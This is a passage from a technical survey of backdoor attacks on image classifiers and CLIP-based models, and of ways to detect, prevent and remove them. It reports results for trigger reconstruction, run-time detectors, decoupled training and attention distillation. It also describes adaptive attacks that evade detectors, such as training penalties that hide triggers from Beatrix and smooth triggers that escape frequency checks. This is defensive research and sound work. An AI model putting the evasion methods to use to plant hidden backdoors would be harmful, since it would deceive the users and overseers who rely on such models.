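| August 2020 | 144 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 288 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 288 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | 216 | – | 0.86 | – |

The best scores are good and stayed about the same from round to round. They are less impressive than 98% accuracy on BadNets models, but the test was more realistic. An AUC of 0.9 still means that in one of every ten pairs of a clean and a backdoored model, the clean one looks more suspicious. The scores also combine polygon and filter triggers, so they don't show how much harder the filters were to detect.

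Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger search was arguably the program's most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger. It had acceptable results in more than half of the program's rounds, which also covered text, object detection and other tasks. Methods that look for statistical anomalies in a model's weights were faster, but they worked best on small models and when similar models were available for comparison.

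One limit they list is that the approach assumes a trigger that is consistent and small "in the feature space". The search had widened by then from Neural Cleanse, which needs a small change in the pixels, but this assumption is close to FeatureRE's limits on how much the features may vary and how many the mask may cover. A trigger that spreads through many features, or produces different features in different pictures, could still escape. The search can also struggle when several triggers lead to the same label, or when the trigger looks like a normal pattern in the data.

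Neural Cleanse is also slow because it searches every label in turn. K-Arm works on one label for a few steps, then chooses at random which label to work on next, favoring those whose trigger is small or shrinking quickly. This reduced scanning time by 62% to 99%. The random choice matters because the real target may not stand out at first. In one TrojAI model, the target label's reconstructed trigger was larger than those of many other labels until the fifth round of the search, and only later became unusually small.

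Object detectors take even longer to test, because the search also has to consider many possible objects and positions. Reese and colleagues report that existing methods such as ABS and Neural Cleanse needed about 50 hours per model, while the competition allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN usually finished in a few hundred seconds, partly by restricting the search to polygons. That restriction is reasonable for objects in the physical world, but it excludes functional triggers.

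### Clean models with triggers of their own

False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI. If a small change makes a model confuse two traffic signs, an attacker may have planted that weakness, or the model may just be bad at telling the signs apart. The organizers tried to reduce this ambiguity by building models that were accurate and hard to mislead with adversarial perturbations. An ordinary downloaded model may be neither, so a detector that does well in the competition could raise more false alarms on such models.

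*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a natural backdoor as a fixed transformation that makes a normally trained model give the wrong label, although a person would still recognize the original object. Only the rule has to be fixed, so a filter or a function that computes a different pattern for each picture also counts.

They collected 56 normally trained models from the internet, most of them image classifiers, and searched for natural counterparts of 20 known attacks. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused 93.8% of the 50,000 validation pictures to get the same label. By comparison, the planted patch in one of the backdoored models they examined covered 4.6%.

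Natural backdoors are not limited to patches. In another clean ImageNet classifier, Tao and colleagues found a function that computed a pattern and a position for each picture, like a dynamic trigger. The patterns covered 6% of the picture, the same as in the planted attack used for comparison, and made the model classify every picture of a cat as a bird. A defender who found this function in an unfamiliar model would have good reason to suspect an attack.

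Neural Cleanse considers only one mask and one pattern per label, which limits how many accidental weaknesses it can find. If F can be any small neural network, the search has far more ways to force a label in a clean model, which can cause false alarms. The limits on F and the mask reduce this risk, but strict limits can also miss backdoors. In the tests with input-specific triggers, Wang, Mei and colleagues varied how far F(x) could differ from x. With the strictest limit, FeatureRE detected 18 of 20 backdoored models and flagged no clean ones. With the loosest, it detected all 20 but also flagged three of 20 clean models.

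Even a low false-alarm rate matters when few models have backdoors. Suppose a defender checks 1,000 models, ten of them backdoored, using a test that detects 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. The test will find about nine backdoors and raise about 50 false alarms. Experiments in which half the models have backdoors don't show this problem.

A second check can remove some false alarms. Ex-Ray, another method that came out of TrojAI, tests whether a suspected trigger only imitates the normal difference between two classes. Suppose a search finds a patch that turns trucks into cars. Ex-Ray first finds the smallest group of neurons whose activations, when swapped between trucks and cars, make the network label each as the other. It then does the same for trucks with and without the patch. If the two groups overlap substantially, the patch probably works by adding the features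 of a car, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Reese and colleagues report that this improved the overall accuracy of ABS by 17–41% and that of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

Whether a natural backdoor should count as a false alarm depends on what the defender wants to know. If the defender wants to know whether a supplier tampered with the model, it should, and acting on it could mean accusing an honest supplier. The distinction between natural and planted backdoors matters much less if the defender only wants to know whether the model is safe to use. Tao and colleagues argue that both types are equally dangerous because an attacker can exploit either. This is true for an attacker who has access to the model and can run the same search, but an attacker who planted a trigger already knows it.

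### Image-text models

Many newer image classifiers build on CLIP, an OpenAI model with one network that encodes pictures and another that encodes text. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a phrase for each label, such as "a photo of a dog", and chooses the closest match. A company can adapt CLIP to its own pictures through prompt tuning. In the version studied here, training leaves both encoders unchanged and only changes a small added network that adjusts the phrases to each picture. If the company pays someone else to do the tuning, the provider can plant a backdoor in the small network.

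Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, search such models for a faint pattern δ that covers the whole picture. For each label c, they minimize

−average[s_c(x + δ) − max s_k(x + δ)], with |δ| ≤ 4/255 at every pixel

Here s_c is the model's score for label c, and the maximum is over all other labels k, so the expression in brackets is the lead of c over the highest-scoring other label. The search limits the change at each pixel to about 1.6% of the brightness range, instead of using a mask and penalizing large areas. This suits a faint trigger over the whole image much better.

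CLIP-Inspector can use 1,000 unlabeled photographs of things that the model doesn't classify, because these backdoors also work on unfamiliar pictures. For each label, it runs about 32 optimization steps, then measures how often δ produces the label and how easily the search succeeded. It combines these into one score per label and flags the model if the highest score is at least two standard deviations above the average for all labels.

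Jindal's team tested this on ten datasets, each with one clean model and four backdoored ones. BadCLIP used a faint pattern over the whole image, SIBA used a faint, sparse pattern, and the other two attacks used a blend and WaNet's warp. The team compared their method with Neural Cleanse and with Pixel Backdoor, which tries to change as few pixels as possible. For each attack, the table shows how many of the ten models had their target label identified by each method.

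| Attack | CLIP-Inspector | Neural Cleanse | Pixel Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| Blend | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| SIBA | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 8 | 1 | 2 |

CLIP-Inspector correctly classified 47 of the 50 models as clean or backdoored. Its AUC was 0.973, compared with 0.687 for Pixel Backdoor and 0.495 for Neural Cleanse, which did no better than guessing. It checked 50 labels in less than an hour, while the other two took six to eight hours.

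The result for the warp is surprising, because adding the same pattern to every picture can't reproduce a warp. But the search only has to find a pattern that has the same effect on the model as the attacker's trigger. The warp models may have had a weakness similar to that of WaNet models trained without the noise mode. Jindal and colleagues also used the substitute pattern, δ, to repair the warp models. Fine-tuning them on correctly labeled pictures that carried δ reduced the average ASR from 93.0% to 5.3%, with no loss of clean accuracy.

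The false-alarm rate is less certain, because CLIP-Inspector flagged one clean model out of only ten. The threshold is also fairly low. If the scores of 50 clean labels followed a normal distribution, the highest would be more than two standard deviations above the average about two thirds of the time. The actual scores evidently passed the threshold less often, but a defender can't count on that. Jindal and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with a few known clean and backdoored models, if available. They also gave the search a list of at most 50 candidate labels that always included the real target. They did not test input-specific triggers, for which a single substitute pattern is much less likely to exist.

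An attacker can try to make the trigger so specific that no substitute works. Using the same principle as WaNet's noise mode, Jindal's team trained models to respond to the exact BadCLIP pattern but give the correct label when the pattern had small random changes. The ASR of the reconstructed patterns fell by about 20%, but CLIP-Inspector still detected the backdoors reliably. The training weakened the attack more than the defense, since the ASR of the real trigger fell by 30–40%.

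### A search that names the wrong label

A list of candidate labels is not always available, because CLIP can compare a picture with any phrase. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InverTune*, identify the target label before they search for the trigger. They compute a single adversarial perturbation that makes the model misclassify pictures in general, without aiming for any particular label. They then choose the label

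t = argmax (P_adv(y) − P_clean(y))

where P_clean(y) is the share of pictures that the model assigns to label y, and P_adv(y) is the share after adding the perturbation. The target is therefore the label that gains the most pictures. The idea is that a backdoor creates a weak point in the model, and a perturbation that looks for any error will tend to exploit it.

InverTune uses this label to search for a mask and a pattern, much as Neural Cleanse does. It adds terms that keep the picture's appearance and encoding close to the original, then fine-tunes the neurons that respond most to the trigger it finds. Sun and colleagues report that this reduced the ASR of BadCLIP, an advanced attack that uses an optimized patch, from 98.36% to 0.49%. Jindal's experiments use a different attack with the same name.

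In *GARD*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) showed how much this success depends on the patch. They planted the patch version of BadCLIP in a CLIP model with "banana" as the target. InverTune's perturbation, which they describe as a local patch, made the model label 76.3% of pictures "banana", so InverTune identified the target correctly. They then replaced the attacker's patch with a faint pattern over the whole image and kept the other settings the same. The backdoor still worked on 93.8% of pictures, but InverTune identified the target as "screen", and its perturbation made the model label hardly any pictures "banana".

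InverTune's repair failed mainly because it used the wrong label. After the repair, the backdoor still worked on 72.6% of pictures. When Wang, Cai and colleagues gave InverTune the correct label and changed nothing else, that figure fell to 3.5%, with the same clean accuracy. The later search for a mask and a pattern was therefore good enough for the repair, even though the real trigger covered the whole image.

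They found the same error with BadVision, an attack that already uses a pattern over the whole image. The target was "mushroom", but InverTune selected "maraca", whose share of predictions rose from 0.1% to 8.7%. The share for "mushroom" rose only from 0.3% to 1.0%. After the repair, the backdoor still worked on 55.7% of images.

A perturbation of the same type as the trigger reveals the target label. Wang, Cai and colleagues computed two types of perturbation for 256 clean pictures, a faint pattern over the whole image and a patch in the middle, and ranked 1,000 labels by how much each perturbation increased their probability. In the BadVision model, the real target ranked first with the faint pattern but 218th with the patch. In a model with the patch version of BadCLIP, it ranked first with the patch and 147th with the faint pattern. The patch didn't have to match the attacker's, which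 was half as wide and in a corner.

A defender who doesn't know the form of the trigger could try both perturbations, but would often end up with two suspect labels. The strength of the response may not show which label is right. In the banana experiment, the second model assigned 73.0% of pictures to the wrong label, almost as many as the first model assigned to the right one.

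## Can poisoned samples be caught without knowing the trigger's form?

A defender can catch many triggered samples without guessing the trigger's form, even when each picture has a different trigger. The detector checks whether the network processes a picture the way it processes other pictures with the same label, so it doesn't need to reconstruct the trigger. However, the defender needs a triggered picture to examine, either in the training data or among the inputs at run time.

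### Correlations between features

Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures work best when the latent features of clean and poisoned samples have clearly different averages. Ma and colleagues argue that input-specific triggers make this difference too small to be useful. Their detector, Beatrix, also checks which features are active together.

Suppose a layer has only two features. Clean pictures of one class produce the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often, while triggered pictures with the same predicted label produce (1, 1) and (0, 0) equally often. Both groups average (0.5, 0.5), so comparing averages can't distinguish them. But the product of the two features is always 0 for clean pictures and averages 0.5 for triggered ones.

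In general, if a is a column of feature values with average μ, then

average of a aᵀ = μμᵀ + S

where a aᵀ contains the product of every pair of features, and the covariance matrix S records how the features vary together. Two groups with the same μ can still differ in S. In the example, the covariance of the two features is −0.25 for clean pictures and +0.25 for triggered ones, which accounts for the whole difference of 0.5.

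An earlier detector called SCAn, from *Demon in the Variant* (2019), depends on the averages. Its designers wanted to catch triggers that only work on certain classes, which STRIP tends to miss. SCAn assumes that features vary around their average in the same way in every class and follow a normal distribution. It then tests whether the samples with a given label fit one such group or two. Ma and colleagues show that for a class with n₁ clean and n₂ triggered samples, the test statistic comes to

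L = n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) · (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ S⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two averages. If they are equal, L is 0 however different the groups are in other ways. L also depends on the number of triggered samples. With 100 clean samples, the first factor is about 1 for a single triggered sample and about 33 for 50 of them. By the estimate of SCAn's own designers, it needs roughly 50 triggered pictures before it becomes reliable. An attacker could have fooled a face-recognition lock dozens of times by then.

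Beatrix can judge a single picture. In a convolutional layer, each channel produces a small map that shows where in the picture it found its feature. Beatrix takes two of these maps, multiplies them position by position, and adds up the products. It does this for every pair of channels:

G = v vᵀ

Here v has one row per channel and one column per position, and G is called a Gram matrix. A layer with 512 channels gives 131,328 different entries, including the product of each channel with itself. Beatrix repeats the calculation with the activations raised to the second, third and fourth powers, which gives more weight to strong activations.

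The defender first computes these entries for about 30 clean pictures per class and finds each entry's median and median absolute deviation (MAD). For a new picture, an entry counts as normal if it is within ten MADs of the median for the predicted label. Beatrix measures how far the other entries fall outside this range and averages the result over all entries. It flags the picture if the average is above a threshold that, for example, 95% of clean pictures stay below.

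In the two-feature example, this test would catch a picture with values (1, 1) but miss one with (0, 0), because its product is the same as a clean picture's. A real layer has so many pairs of channels that a triggered picture is much less likely to look normal in all of them.

Ma and colleagues compared Beatrix with three other run-time detectors on 4,000 pictures per dataset, half of them triggered. One of those detectors, SentiNet, cuts out the region that most influences the prediction and pastes it onto other pictures to see whether it changes their labels. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of triggered pictures a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

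| Detector | Fixed patterns, traffic signs | Fixed patterns, CIFAR-10 | Input-specific, traffic signs | Input-specific, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 91.9% | 91.7% | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| SentiNet | 93.8% | 93.5% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 91.4% | 93.5% | 75.3% | 33.0% |
| Beatrix | 98.1% | 97.2% | 99.8% | 97.2% |

A detector that flagged every picture would score 66.7% in this test. STRIP scored far lower on input-specific triggers because it caught less than a quarter of them. SCAn did better on traffic signs than expected for a method that depends on averages, so the averages there must still have differed somewhat.

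The paper's abstract gives a different comparison, an F1 score of 91.1% for Beatrix against 36.9% for the state of the art. These scores are for a separate task, finding the target labels of 43 traffic-sign models with input-specific triggers. The 36.9% is SCAn's score. MNTD scored 69.4% in the same table, but it only judged whether a model had a backdoor, not which label was the target. Activation Clustering found 74.4% of the target labels, but only 6% of the labels it flagged were real targets.

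Beatrix also worked on several functional triggers. On ImageNet, its F1 score against ISSBA's picture-dependent noise was 98.7%, compared with 24.6% for STRIP. It caught 98.5% of traffic signs with Refool's reflections while wrongly flagging 1% of clean pictures. WaNet's warp was the hardest to detect of the image triggers for which Ma and colleagues report such rates. On CIFAR-10, Beatrix caught 89.9% of warped pictures at a false-alarm rate of 5%. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught only 77.5% of spoken commands containing a fixed burst of noise a twentieth of a second long.

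Beatrix needs little clean data. Eight clean pictures per class were enough to identify the target label, and with 30 per class, it still worked when up to five of them carried triggers. This tolerance is useful because a defender can't easily check a supposedly clean picture for an invisible trigger.

An attacker who controls training can make triggered pictures harder to detect by penalizing differences between their Gram matrices and those of clean pictures. The table shows how this affected Beatrix on CIFAR-10 as Ma and colleagues increased the penalty's weight.

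| Weight of penalty | Clean accuracy | ASR | Detection at 1% false alarms | Detection at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 92.7% | 98.1% | 87.2% | 97.6% |
| 0.1 | 91.8% | 96.2% | 76.6% | 94.3% |
| 0.5 | 89.8% | 94.6% | 51.7% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 69.5% | 85.1% | 14.0% | 40.5% |

Ma and colleagues emphasize that Beatrix only becomes ineffective when the model is much worse, but the third row is more worrying for a defender. In that row, clean accuracy was about four percentage points lower than with the ordinary attack, and almost half of the triggered pictures passed the stricter test. On traffic signs, detection was still 93.6% at the same weight.

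### Making the picture or the network more extreme

Beatrix requires access to the network's inner layers. A customer of an online service may receive only a label for each picture, which isn't enough for STRIP either. For this situation, *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed brightening the picture repeatedly and checking whether the label changes.

The idea builds on the earlier finding that lighter shades of a gray patch work as well as the original. A defender doesn't know where the trigger is, so SCALE-UP multiplies every pixel in the picture by the same factor, with 1 (white) as the upper limit. The score is the share of brightened pictures that keep the original label:

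SPC(x) = (number of factors n for which C(n · x) = C(x)) / (number of factors tried)

C is the label the model returns, and the factors might be 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. For example, a model might label a clean photograph of a dog "dog" at factors 3 and 5, then "bird" at 7 and "airplane" at 9 and 11 as the details disappear. The score would be 2/5, or 0.4. A triggered photograph that kept the target label at all five factors would score 1.

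In their first experiment, Guo and colleagues brightened clean CIFAR-10 pictures and ones with either a patch or ISSBA's noise as the trigger. The backdoored models' average confidence in the original label fell for clean pictures but stayed fairly stable for triggered ones. In a clean model, it fell for both. Unlike STRIP, SCALE-UP therefore doesn't rely on the trigger still working when another picture is laid over it.

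Guo and colleagues report that STRIP's AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.989 for the patch trigger, but only 0.498 for ISSBA and 0.475 for the WaNet warp, no better than guessing.

The theory behind SCALE-UP is narrower than the observation. Guo and colleagues prove that a triggered picture keeps its label when brightened if the number of poisoned training samples approaches the number of clean ones and the network behaves like a simpler type of model. They also define the trigger as a fixed mask and pattern, so the proof covers patches and blends but not warps or input-specific triggers. In the first experiment, they poisoned enough of the data to raise the attack success rate to at least 99%, so the effect could be weaker for an attacker who poisons only a few pictures.

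Brightening also has a practical limit. At a factor of 3, every pixel above a third of full brightness becomes white, and at 11, every pixel above about a tenth does. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes two consequences. A white square, the most common trigger in this research, can vanish into a white background, so the label changes and the picture looks clean. A clean picture that is mostly black and white barely changes, so its label stays the same and it looks triggered.

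Pictures in some classes also keep their predicted labels under brightening more often than pictures in others. If the defender has a few clean pictures of each class, SCALE-UP can adjust for this by comparing a picture's score with the usual scores for its predicted label.

Hou and colleagues avoid the brightness limit by scaling the network's weights, which have no maximum. Their method, IBD-PSC, uses the batch normalization layers found in many image classifiers. Such a layer standardizes each feature a with its mean and standard deviation, then rescales it:

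b = γ · (a − mean) / (standard deviation) + β

The network learns γ and β during training. IBD-PSC multiplies both by 1.5 in the last few of these layers, then in progressively more layers, working back toward the input, which produces several altered copies of the network. A picture's score is the copies' average confidence in the label the original network gave it, and a high score suggests a trigger.

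Hou and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how the features are distributed, that a backdoored network assigns any input to the target label once the input's features are inflated enough. A clean picture of a truck therefore loses the label "truck", while a triggered picture keeps the target label it already had.

Hou and colleagues also observed this for three triggers on CIFAR-10: a patch, the WaNet warp, and BATT, which represents physical attacks in their comparison. As they scaled more layers, average confidence stayed nearly constant for triggered images but fell for clean ones. In a clean network, it fell at almost the same rate for both. The warp result is encouraging because it depends on how the network responds to the trigger rather than on any pattern in the pixels. They report that the method was effective against 13 attacks in total.

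The same theorem suggests that false alarms are most likely for clean pictures from the target class. These pictures already have the target label, so scaling the weights should not change it. An overall false-alarm rate could hide this problem because it averages over all classes. IBD-PSC also needs access to the weights, and some clean pictures to decide how many layers to scale. Vision transformers usually have a different type of normalization, so they would require an adapted version.

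### Following a picture through the layers

A single layer may not contain enough evidence if the attacker has trained the network to hide the trigger there. TED (Topological Evolution Dynamics, 2024) therefore compares a picture with clean pictures in every layer.

In each layer, the defender sorts the clean pictures by how close their latent features are to those of the input. The defender then records the position of the first one that belongs to the input's predicted class. *TED-LaST* (2025) describes the result as a list

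TED(x) = [K₁(x), K₂(x), …, K_N(x)]

where K₁ is the position in the first layer and K_N the position in the last. An outlier detector trained on the lists of clean pictures then decides whether a new list is unusual.

Suppose a network has five layers, and at each layer we record how the nearest dog ranks among an image's neighbors. A clean photograph of a dog might have the ranks 6, 3, 1, 1, 1, since other dogs become its closest neighbors as the network detects more of the animal's features. A truck with a trigger for "dog" might have 40, 55, 62, 20, 1, because it stays far from the dogs through most of the layers and moves close to them only near the end. This happens whether the trigger is a sticker, a warp or a pattern computed from that particular truck.

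Ranks are also easier to compare between layers than distances, because one layer's features may be a hundred times larger than another's. But the method relies on the triggered picture starting out far from the target class. It will probably work less well if the attacker only wants cats classified as dogs, since cats may already be close to dogs in the early layers.

An attacker who controls the training might also try to move triggered pictures toward the target class earlier and more gradually. *TED-LaST* examines the original TED under such adaptive attacks and proposes a more robust version. An attacker has to hide the trigger in many layers at once to defeat this kind of detector, but the Beatrix experiment shows that a penalty during training can help an attacker considerably in at least one setting.

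A shortage of clean pictures is another problem. If the defender has just one clean picture for each of ten classes, the rank can only run from 1 to 10, and an unrepresentative dog picture could make every other dog look suspicious. *TED++* (2025) addresses this by modeling the region that clean features occupy in each layer as a tube, then ranking a sample relative to the tube's boundary instead of against all the points in the space. Its main claim is that it still detects poisoned inputs reliably when clean data is extremely scarce. This would make the approach more practical, but it doesn't by itself handle triggers designed to stay inside the tube.

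Newer detectors thus work under some of the conditions where older ones fail. However, Abbasi and colleagues warn in their survey that run-time checks in general add delay and false alarms, and that input-aware triggers or triggers that survive transformations can evade them. Beatrix is a partial exception. It caught input-aware triggers well and took about 35 microseconds per traffic sign, compared with 0.04 seconds for STRIP and 13.6 seconds for SCAn.

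### Traces in the frequencies of a picture

Some triggers can be detected from a picture's statistics, without using the network. A picture can be written as a sum of waves, where low frequencies represent gradual changes, such as the shading of a sky, and high frequencies represent abrupt changes between neighboring pixels. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) reports that many triggers leave strong high-frequency traces that natural pictures don't have.

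For example, a row of four pixels in a smooth patch of sky might have the values 100, 102, 104 and 106. A crude measure of the row's highest-frequency content is the sum of the first and third values minus the sum of the second and fourth, here 204 − 208, or −4. If an attacker makes the third pixel white, with a value of 255, the trigger's sharp edge raises the result to 355 − 208, or 147.

This check needs neither the model nor a known target label, so a defender can use it on both training data and run-time inputs. It can also catch triggers that differ between images, provided they all leave the same kind of trace. With ISSBA, for example, it wouldn't matter that the noise generated for one image fails to activate the backdoor when added to another.

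A smooth trigger can evade this measure. If the attacker instead brightens the four pixels by 10, 20, 20 and 10, the values become 110, 122, 124 and 116. The measure is then 234 − 238, which is again −4, although the total brightness has increased by 60. The paper that reported the high-frequency traces also presents a trigger that avoids them and shows that it still works well as an attack.

Functional triggers are often smooth already. A sepia filter recolors the picture without adding edges, and the WaNet warp tends to soften edges slightly by averaging neighboring pixels. A detector that flags too much high-frequency content would probably miss both, though one that also flags too little might detect the softening. Frequency checks are therefore more useful alongside the other detectors than in place of them.

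### Preventing the network from learning the backdoor

A defender who has the training data and controls training can track how fast the network learns each sample. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) aims to train a clean model directly on poisoned data by isolating samples that the network learns unusually fast, then using them to break the connection between the trigger and the target label.

Learning speed can help reveal poisoned samples because a trigger is often easier to recognize than an object. A network needs many examples to tell dogs from cats in every pose, but fewer to recognize a yellow square that looks much the same each time. Early in training, it might give the supplied label a probability of 80% for a poisoned picture and 20% for a clean one. The usual loss, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, would then be 0.22 for the poisoned picture and 1.61 for the clean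 one. The defender would flag the pictures with the lowest losses as suspicious.

Researchers disagreed on whether networks learn poisoned samples faster than clean ones. An earlier study had found that networks are more accurate on clean samples in the first stage of training, but *Anti-Backdoor Learning* objects that the study only covered simple BadNets attacks. Detecting poisoned samples by how quickly they are learned depends on the trigger being easy to learn. This is plausible for a fixed patch or a strong color filter, but less so for a trigger that the network must compare with the content of each picture.

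The alternative is to stop the network from learning trigger features in the first place. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, observed that poisoned pictures form a separate cluster in the latent features after ordinary training, because the supplied labels reward the network for grouping them. If the network learns its features without labels, a truck with a sticker ends up near other trucks. Their method, known as DBD, uses this in three stages:

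1. The network learns features from the pictures alone. It sees two randomly altered versions of each picture, with changes in cropping, color and sharpness, and learns to give both versions similar features. The alterations also damage many triggers.
2. The defender freezes these features and trains only the final layers, using the supplied labels. A poisoned truck labeled "dog" now has the features of a truck, so its label looks like a mistake and its loss is high. The defender keeps the labels of the half of the data with the lowest loss.
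3. The defender removes the other labels and trains the whole network on both halves, which makes some use of the pictures without trusting their labels.

DBD treats a high loss as suspicious, whereas Anti-Backdoor Learning treats a low loss as suspicious. These criteria are compatible because the trigger makes the wrong label easy to predict in ordinary training, but in DBD's second stage the network has hardly any features that represent the trigger.

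Huang and colleagues tested DBD on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training images poisoned. The table compares DBD with ShrinkPad and with Neural Cleanse followed by retraining. The first three numeric columns show the ASR.

| Defense | Patch | Blend | Warp (WaNet) | Clean accuracy with warp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.3% | 98.6% | 94.3% |
| Neural Cleanse | 2.3% | 5.7% | 98.5% | 92.4% |
| ShrinkPad | 10.3% | 55.7% | 85.6% | 74.8% |
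| DBD | 1.0% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 91.2% |

Neural Cleanse was useless against the warp, and ShrinkPad helped little while making the classifier much less accurate. For DBD, however, the warp was the easiest of the three triggers to defend against. DBD reduced clean accuracy moderately. Huang and colleagues report a drop of less than two percentage points for attacks with wrong labels, but their CIFAR-10 table shows drops of 2.5 points for the patch and 3.1 for the warp.

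On 30 classes from ImageNet, DBD reduced the warp's ASR from 96.2% to 0.3%, with slightly higher clean accuracy. However, this was an easier version of the attack. WaNet's original settings barely worked when the attacker could only change the data, so Huang and colleagues used a stronger warp and left out the noise mode, which had cut the ASR to 31.7%. The CIFAR-10 test kept the noise mode, so it is better evidence.

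A further experiment shows that learning features without labels accounts for most of the drop in ASR. When the researchers used features from ordinary training but kept the later stages, the ASR stayed above 98% for all four attacks they tried. With label-free features and ordinary training of the final layers, the ASR was between 5% and 12%, but clean accuracy was only about 80% to 82%. The last stage restored most of the lost accuracy.

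DBD's second stage can also serve as a detector. Huang and colleagues compared it with the two older methods that search training data, Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering, using the warp on CIFAR-10. Spectral Signatures removed 750 pictures from the target class, but none were poisoned. About a third of that class was poisoned, so removing pictures at random would have worked better. When models were retrained on data filtered by either older method, the warp still had an ASR of at least 98%. Of the 25,000 pictures in the half that DBD kept as trusted, only 38 were poisoned.

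The comparison is somewhat unfair to Spectral Signatures. The researchers set its upper limit on poisoned samples to at most 1,500 when there were 2,500, so it couldn't have removed them all even with perfect scores. But the low limit doesn't explain why the method chose clean images first.

DBD needs no set of clean pictures, but it takes considerably more computation than ordinary training. Huang and colleagues estimate that learning without labels takes roughly four times as much, though they shorten this stage, and that the final stage takes about twice as much. The defender must also choose how many labels to trust. If the trusted part is too large, it can contain enough poisoned samples to recreate the backdoor.

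An attacker could try to design a trigger that makes poisoned pictures cluster together even when the network learns without labels. Huang and colleagues optimized such a trigger over the whole picture, using the clean data and without requiring the change to be inconspicuous. The attack success rate was 99.7% with ordinary training and 1.0% with DBD. They suggest that the trigger was tailored to one set of learned features and lost its effect when the defender trained a new network from a random start.

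DBD's result on dynamic triggers doesn't cover input-specific ones. Huang and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.4% for MESA, using an attack from Qiao and colleagues' work on MESA. Huang and colleagues exclude Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack because it requires the attacker to control training, whereas with DBD the defender controls it. MESA kept clean accuracy higher, at 94.8% against 92.4% for DBD, and it can repair a finished model when the training data is no longer available.

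## Can a backdoor be removed without reconstructing its trigger?

A defender can often disable a trigger without reconstructing it. Neural Cleanse and MESA repair a model by retraining it on a reconstructed trigger, so the repair can fail if the reconstruction isn't close enough. Other methods change the model's weights directly and need only a small set of clean images. In several tests, they removed warps and input-specific triggers more easily than patches. But some of these methods failed badly on particular triggers, and it is hard to prove that a backdoor is completely gone.

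The form of the trigger matters less here because every trigger has to act through the model's weights. Suppose a model f has weights θ, and the attacker's trigger is T. The defender wants new weights θ′ that satisfy two conditions for every picture x with the correct label y:

f(x; θ′) = y and f(T(x); θ′) = y

The defender can test the first condition on clean pictures but can't test the second without T. Each method therefore needs some other clue about which weights the backdoor uses.

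A backdoored model already classifies clean pictures well, so gentle fine-tuning on them changes little. Stronger fine-tuning disturbs the backdoor more, but the model also overfits to the few available pictures. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, measured this tradeoff on CIFAR-10 with 500 clean pictures and six attacks. At a learning rate of 0.01, fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate by 85.2 percentage points on average and clean accuracy by 3.5. Doubling the learning rate increased these reductions to 94.6 and 7.0 points.

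### Using a fine-tuned copy as a teacher

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) gets more out of the same clean pictures by using them twice. The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model, which becomes the teacher. The defender then trains the original model, the student, to classify the pictures correctly while matching the teacher's attention maps. An attention map adds up the squared activations of all channels in a layer at each position, so it indicates where in the picture the layer responds most strongly:

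A = Σᵢ |Fᵢ|²

Here Fᵢ is the map of activations in channel i. For each picture x, the student minimizes

ℓ(S(x), y) + β · Σₗ ‖A_T,l / ‖A_T,l‖ − A_S,l / ‖A_S,l‖‖

S(x) is the student's prediction, and A_T,l and A_S,l are the teacher's and student's attention maps at layer l. Dividing each map by its length ensures that only the pattern of attention counts, not its overall strength. The weight β determines how closely the student must follow the teacher.

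A teacher that still has part of the backdoor can help remove it from the student. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, explain that fine-tuning weakens the trigger's effect and strengthens normal features, and that copying the teacher's attention adds to this improvement. Summing over channels also combines traces of the trigger that may be scattered among many neurons.

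They add that the attention term can change backdoor neurons even when clean images don't activate them. This can't be true of a completely inactive neuron, because the derivative of a squared activation is zero when the activation is zero. The explanation makes more sense for neurons that clean images activate slightly.

The formula does not depend on the trigger's form, but the intuition behind it is clearer for a patch, which draws attention to one spot, than for a warp or color filter, which changes the whole image.

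Li, Lyu and colleagues gave the defender 5% of the clean training data. Across six attacks, NAD reduced the average ASR from 99.0% to 7.2% and clean accuracy from 83.5% to 80.8%. On three functional triggers, the ASR fell to 4.0% for a blend, 2.5% for SIG's stripes and 3.2% for Refool's reflections. The highest remaining ASR was 19.6%, for the Trojan attack, whose patch is optimized to excite particular neurons. Retraining on patches from MESA also worked against BadNets, but did much worse than NAD against a clean-label attack whose poisoned images contained adversarial noise.

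These results depend on settings that are hard to choose in practice. Li, Lyu and colleagues used a different β for each attack, but a real defender doesn't know which attack to expect. They recommend increasing β until clean accuracy falls to the lowest acceptable level. The amount of clean data also matters, and with 1% instead of 5%, the average ASR after NAD was 35.9%. *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also criticizes NAD for leaving a noticeable ASR and lowering accuracy. Their alternative trains the student to match the relationships among the teacher's attention maps as well as the individual maps.

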